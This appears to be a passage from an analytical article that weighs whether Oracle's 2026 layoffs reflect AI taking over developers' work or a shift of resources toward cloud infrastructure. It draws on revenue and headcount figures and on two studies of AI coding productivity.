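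The published remarks do not include the number of developers on these teams or how many people similar products had needed before. Executives also had a reason to stress the gains, because some investors feared a "SaaSpocalypse", in which AI would destroy the business of selling software by subscription. Ellison argued that this applied to other companies, partly because Oracle could write software cheaply.

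On September 10, four days before the layoffs, Sicilia said AI agents would help Oracle and its customers set up new applications at a much lower cost, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. This could reduce the need for consultants in Oracle's services division. But Oracle did not plan to present the product until October, so it had probably not taken over much of the work of the people dismissed in September.

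Sicilia also said on the call that AI was "an accelerator, not a replacement, for packaged applications". He meant the software that customers buy, not Oracle's employees. His figure of more than 2,300 AI agents in use is for customers' agents, so it is weak evidence of how much of Oracle's own work AI does.

### Two explanations and how to test them

One explanation for the layoffs is that AI now does work that employees used to do. Another, which would leave different evidence, is that Oracle is moving money and staff from slow-growing products to fast-growing ones.

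| | If AI does the work | If Oracle is shifting resources |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Holds steady with fewer people | Slows in the products that lose staff |
| Hiring | Oracle leaves the eliminated jobs unfilled | Oracle hires for its growing products |
| Jobs cut | Mainly tasks AI can do, in any product | Mainly jobs in slow-growing products |

The layoffs could reflect both AI taking over work and a shift in spending. Oracle could use AI to maintain an older product with fewer engineers and spend the savings on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI). Its need for cash may have added to the pressure to cut jobs under either explanation.

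Oracle may also have cut some jobs before AI could do the work. Ford's March report for Bloomberg said some of the cuts would fall on jobs that Oracle expected to need less because of AI. If that forecast is wrong, the remaining staff may have to do the work themselves.

### Growth by product

Oracle's results for June through August 2026 show how unevenly its business is growing.

| | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
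|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure (OCI) | $7.4 billion | +121% |
| Cloud applications | $4.2 billion | +10% |
| Software support | $4.9 billion | −1% |
| New software licenses | $0.7 billion | −15% |
| Services | $1.4 billion | +5% |
| Hardware | $0.8 billion | +15% |

Oracle's older software business, support and licenses, shrank by 3 percent. OCI brought in about $4.0 billion of the $4.4 billion increase in total revenue, so Oracle had an obvious reason to move resources there.

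The figures can also serve as a rough test of whether output held up. OCI's revenue depends mostly on how many processors Oracle installs, so it is better to leave it out:

- June–August 2025: $14.9 billion − $3.3 billion = $11.6 billion
- June–August 2026: $19.3 billion − $7.4 billion = $11.9 billion

Revenue from everything else rose by about 3 percent, although Oracle had 13 percent fewer employees at the end of May than a year earlier. This is weak evidence that AI took over some of the work, because customers pay for support and subscriptions under contracts they signed earlier. If Oracle's products got worse after the layoffs, customers could take a year or more to leave.

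Revenue in the services division also rose by 10 percent in fiscal 2026, while its staff shrank by 8 percent. This was partly because outside contractors did some of the work. Oracle spent $54 million less on services employees but $37 million more on contractors, which offset about two-thirds of the saving.

### The jobs Oracle cut

If AI coding tools were the main reason for the job cuts, research and development should have shrunk much faster than the rest of the company. The department's headcount fell 14 percent in fiscal 2026, only slightly more than the 12.5 percent drop across all other departments combined. These are net figures, so new hires may have offset a larger cut among existing developers.

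Of the 21,000 jobs that disappeared that year, 7,000 were in research and development. Even if AI coding tools explained all 7,000, that would be only a third of the total. AI may have replaced work in other departments, but almost all of Oracle's public examples are about writing software.

The 19 percent staff cut in sales and marketing fits the shift in Oracle's business better. OCI is growing through a few enormous contracts, and signing one customer for billions of dollars takes fewer salespeople than selling database licenses to thousands.

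A shift from slow-growing products to fast-growing ones doesn't explain all the September layoffs, though. Millward found people from OCI among those laid off. The health business also lost staff, although Sicilia had just told investors that its growth was accelerating and that Oracle's industry applications had grown by more than 20 percent overall.

Oracle ordered budget cuts across the company before September, and these may explain the layoffs better than AI does. When every team has to spend less, even a growing team can lose people, whether or not AI can do their work.

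### Hiring during the layoffs

Oracle kept hiring for AI and data center roles while it dismissed other staff, according to Hale. This supports the idea that the company was shifting resources, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the cuts. Because of AI, a company can stop replacing programmers who leave and still need more people to run its data centers.

If Oracle hired new software engineers for the same products within a year of the layoffs, AI had probably not taken over the work of the engineers it laid off. Oracle does not publish the information needed to check this, and job advertisements show only which jobs a company says it wants to fill.

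A shortage of AI skills may explain why Oracle would lay off some workers while hiring others. In its annual report, Oracle warned that recruiting people with experience in AI computing had become harder and that it might not succeed in retraining its current employees to use AI tools. But skills can't be the whole explanation, because one person it dismissed in September had worked on returning failed graphics processors to service.

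Some of Oracle's hiring may also be abroad, since it wrote that it recruits in countries where technical expertise costs less. But Oracle told Washington state that the September layoffs there did not result from relocating work, and its workforce abroad also shrank, so hiring abroad probably explains few of the cuts.

### A study of 802 developers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much work AI can take over from programmers. It studies a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year. Productivity meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that the company accepted per engineer each month.

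The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 through April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for other trends at the company. A direct comparison between users and non-users would have exaggerated the effect, because the early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues even before they used AI.

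The company reached its goal after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Only part of that increase came from AI. In their main estimate, the researchers found that AI raised output by 46 percent at the level of use seen in April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using the tools, and by more as they gained experience.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither of which was statistically significant. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

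The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Two other results, on older code and on code review, are especially relevant to Oracle. Output rose by 44 percent in repositories that the company studied had started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The amount of code each reviewer checked doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically grew from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, though reversals would not reveal every defect.

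The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number per developer doubled, so it must have had about 50% more active developers than before. Management chose to expand both its output and its development staff, although higher productivity would have let it do the same work with fewer people.

### From code to finished software

More code does not always mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

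The table shows that three generations of AI tools together had a very large effect on the amount of code and a much smaller effect on finished products. The three generations are tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
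| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of commits rose by 180 percent, but the number of releases, the finished versions that developers make available to users, rose by only 30 percent. The researchers attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for release.

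One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI-generated work and human effort is 0.25. It measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. At 0.25, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise final output only up to a point, because the human steps would still limit it.

The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. Developers published more new apps after the middle of 2025, but total use, measured by ratings and downloads in the first three months after launch, did not increase. Some of the additional apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

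Most of the software Oracle writes is for other businesses or for internal use, and Demirer and colleagues did not study software of this kind. The number of releases is also a less useful measure for such products, because a company may release updates on a fixed schedule and put more into each one.

### What the research implies for Oracle

The productivity gains can be converted into the number of developers a company would need to keep its output the same. If each developer produces 46 percent more, the company needs

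1 ÷ 1.46 = 68 percent of its former staff.

| Measure of output | Gain per developer | Possible cut with the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, all code (He and colleagues) | 46% | 32% |
| Pull requests, newer code | 44% | 31% |
| Pull requests, older code | 12% | 11% |
| Releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 30% | 23% |

Oracle's research and development staff shrank by 14 percent in fiscal 2026. Each remaining employee would have had to produce 16 percent more to keep output the same. Three of the four gains in the table are larger than that, so Oracle's statement that it can build software with fewer people is plausible.

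The claim that AI took over the work is most plausible for new products. The applications Sicilia described were new, and the 2026 study found large gains in newer code. Oracle also maintains a database it has developed for decades and older programs such as PeopleSoft and Siebel, whose support fees still bring in about a quarter of its revenue. If AI helps as little with old code at Oracle as it did at the other company, cutting 14 percent of the people who maintain these products would leave more work for the rest.

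Experienced engineers may be harder to replace than the speed of AI coding tools suggests. When AI writes more code, someone has to decide whether that code is correct and fits the rest of the product. Oracle dismissed senior engineers and architects in March and people with decades of service in September. The company warned in its annual report that restructurings could cause it to lose "valuable institutional knowledge".

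AI tools also cost money. At the company in the study, spending on the main coding tool reached $856 per developer a month, or about $10,300 a year. If Oracle spent that much on each of its 43,000 research and development employees, the cost would be

43,000 × $10,300 ≈ $440 million a year.

Oracle appears to have saved $97,000 per job so far. At that rate, cutting 7,000 jobs would save about $680 million. The tools could cost nearly two-thirds of that. Oracle may pay much less, because not everyone in the department writes code and the company runs its own data centers. But its spending on computer equipment for research and development rose by $132 million in fiscal 2026. Oracle did not say how much of the increase was for AI.

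The research may also understate what AI could do by September, because the data from the 802 developers end in April 2026 and newer models have come out since. Oracle's joint chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors in September that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was trained in an Oracle data center in Texas.

### The dispute over blaming AI

Critics of layoffs use the term "AI washing" for the practice of blaming AI for cuts a company would have made anyway. A company that says AI has made it more efficient sounds better to investors than one that admits it hired too many people or is short of money. Oracle has another incentive to credit AI because it sells AI products and computing power, and its own use of AI helps advertise them.

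Several facts make Oracle's explanation worth taking seriously. Oracle gave it in a regulatory filing, where false claims can have legal consequences, and had described the change in its development teams before the March layoffs. The research shows that large gains in coding are possible. Oracle also did not present AI as the only cause, which a company looking for an excuse might have done.

The evidence against AI as the main cause is stronger than the evidence for it. Oracle has not published any measure of how much work AI took over, sales lost a larger share of its staff than software development, and most of the restructuring served the cloud business. Oracle also had a restructuring plan from 2024 and describes such reorganizations as periodic, so it would probably have cut some jobs even without AI.

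Part of the disagreement is over what it means to say that AI caused a layoff. Bloomberg (2026) described Oracle's restructuring as part of a trend in which technology companies cut staff to offset the high cost of AI, which can happen without AI doing any of the employees' work. A headline about "AI-driven layoffs" can refer to such cuts, but readers may take it to mean that software replaced the employees.

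### Whether state filings named AI

Oracle is not known to have named AI as a cause of the September layoffs in any state filing. The Washington notice does not mention it. SmarterArticles gives no reason for the California layoffs, so a notice there may mention AI.

Oracle discussed the connection between AI and the layoffs in documents for investors, who want to know whether the company is becoming more efficient. It did not mention the connection in the Washington notice or the termination email.
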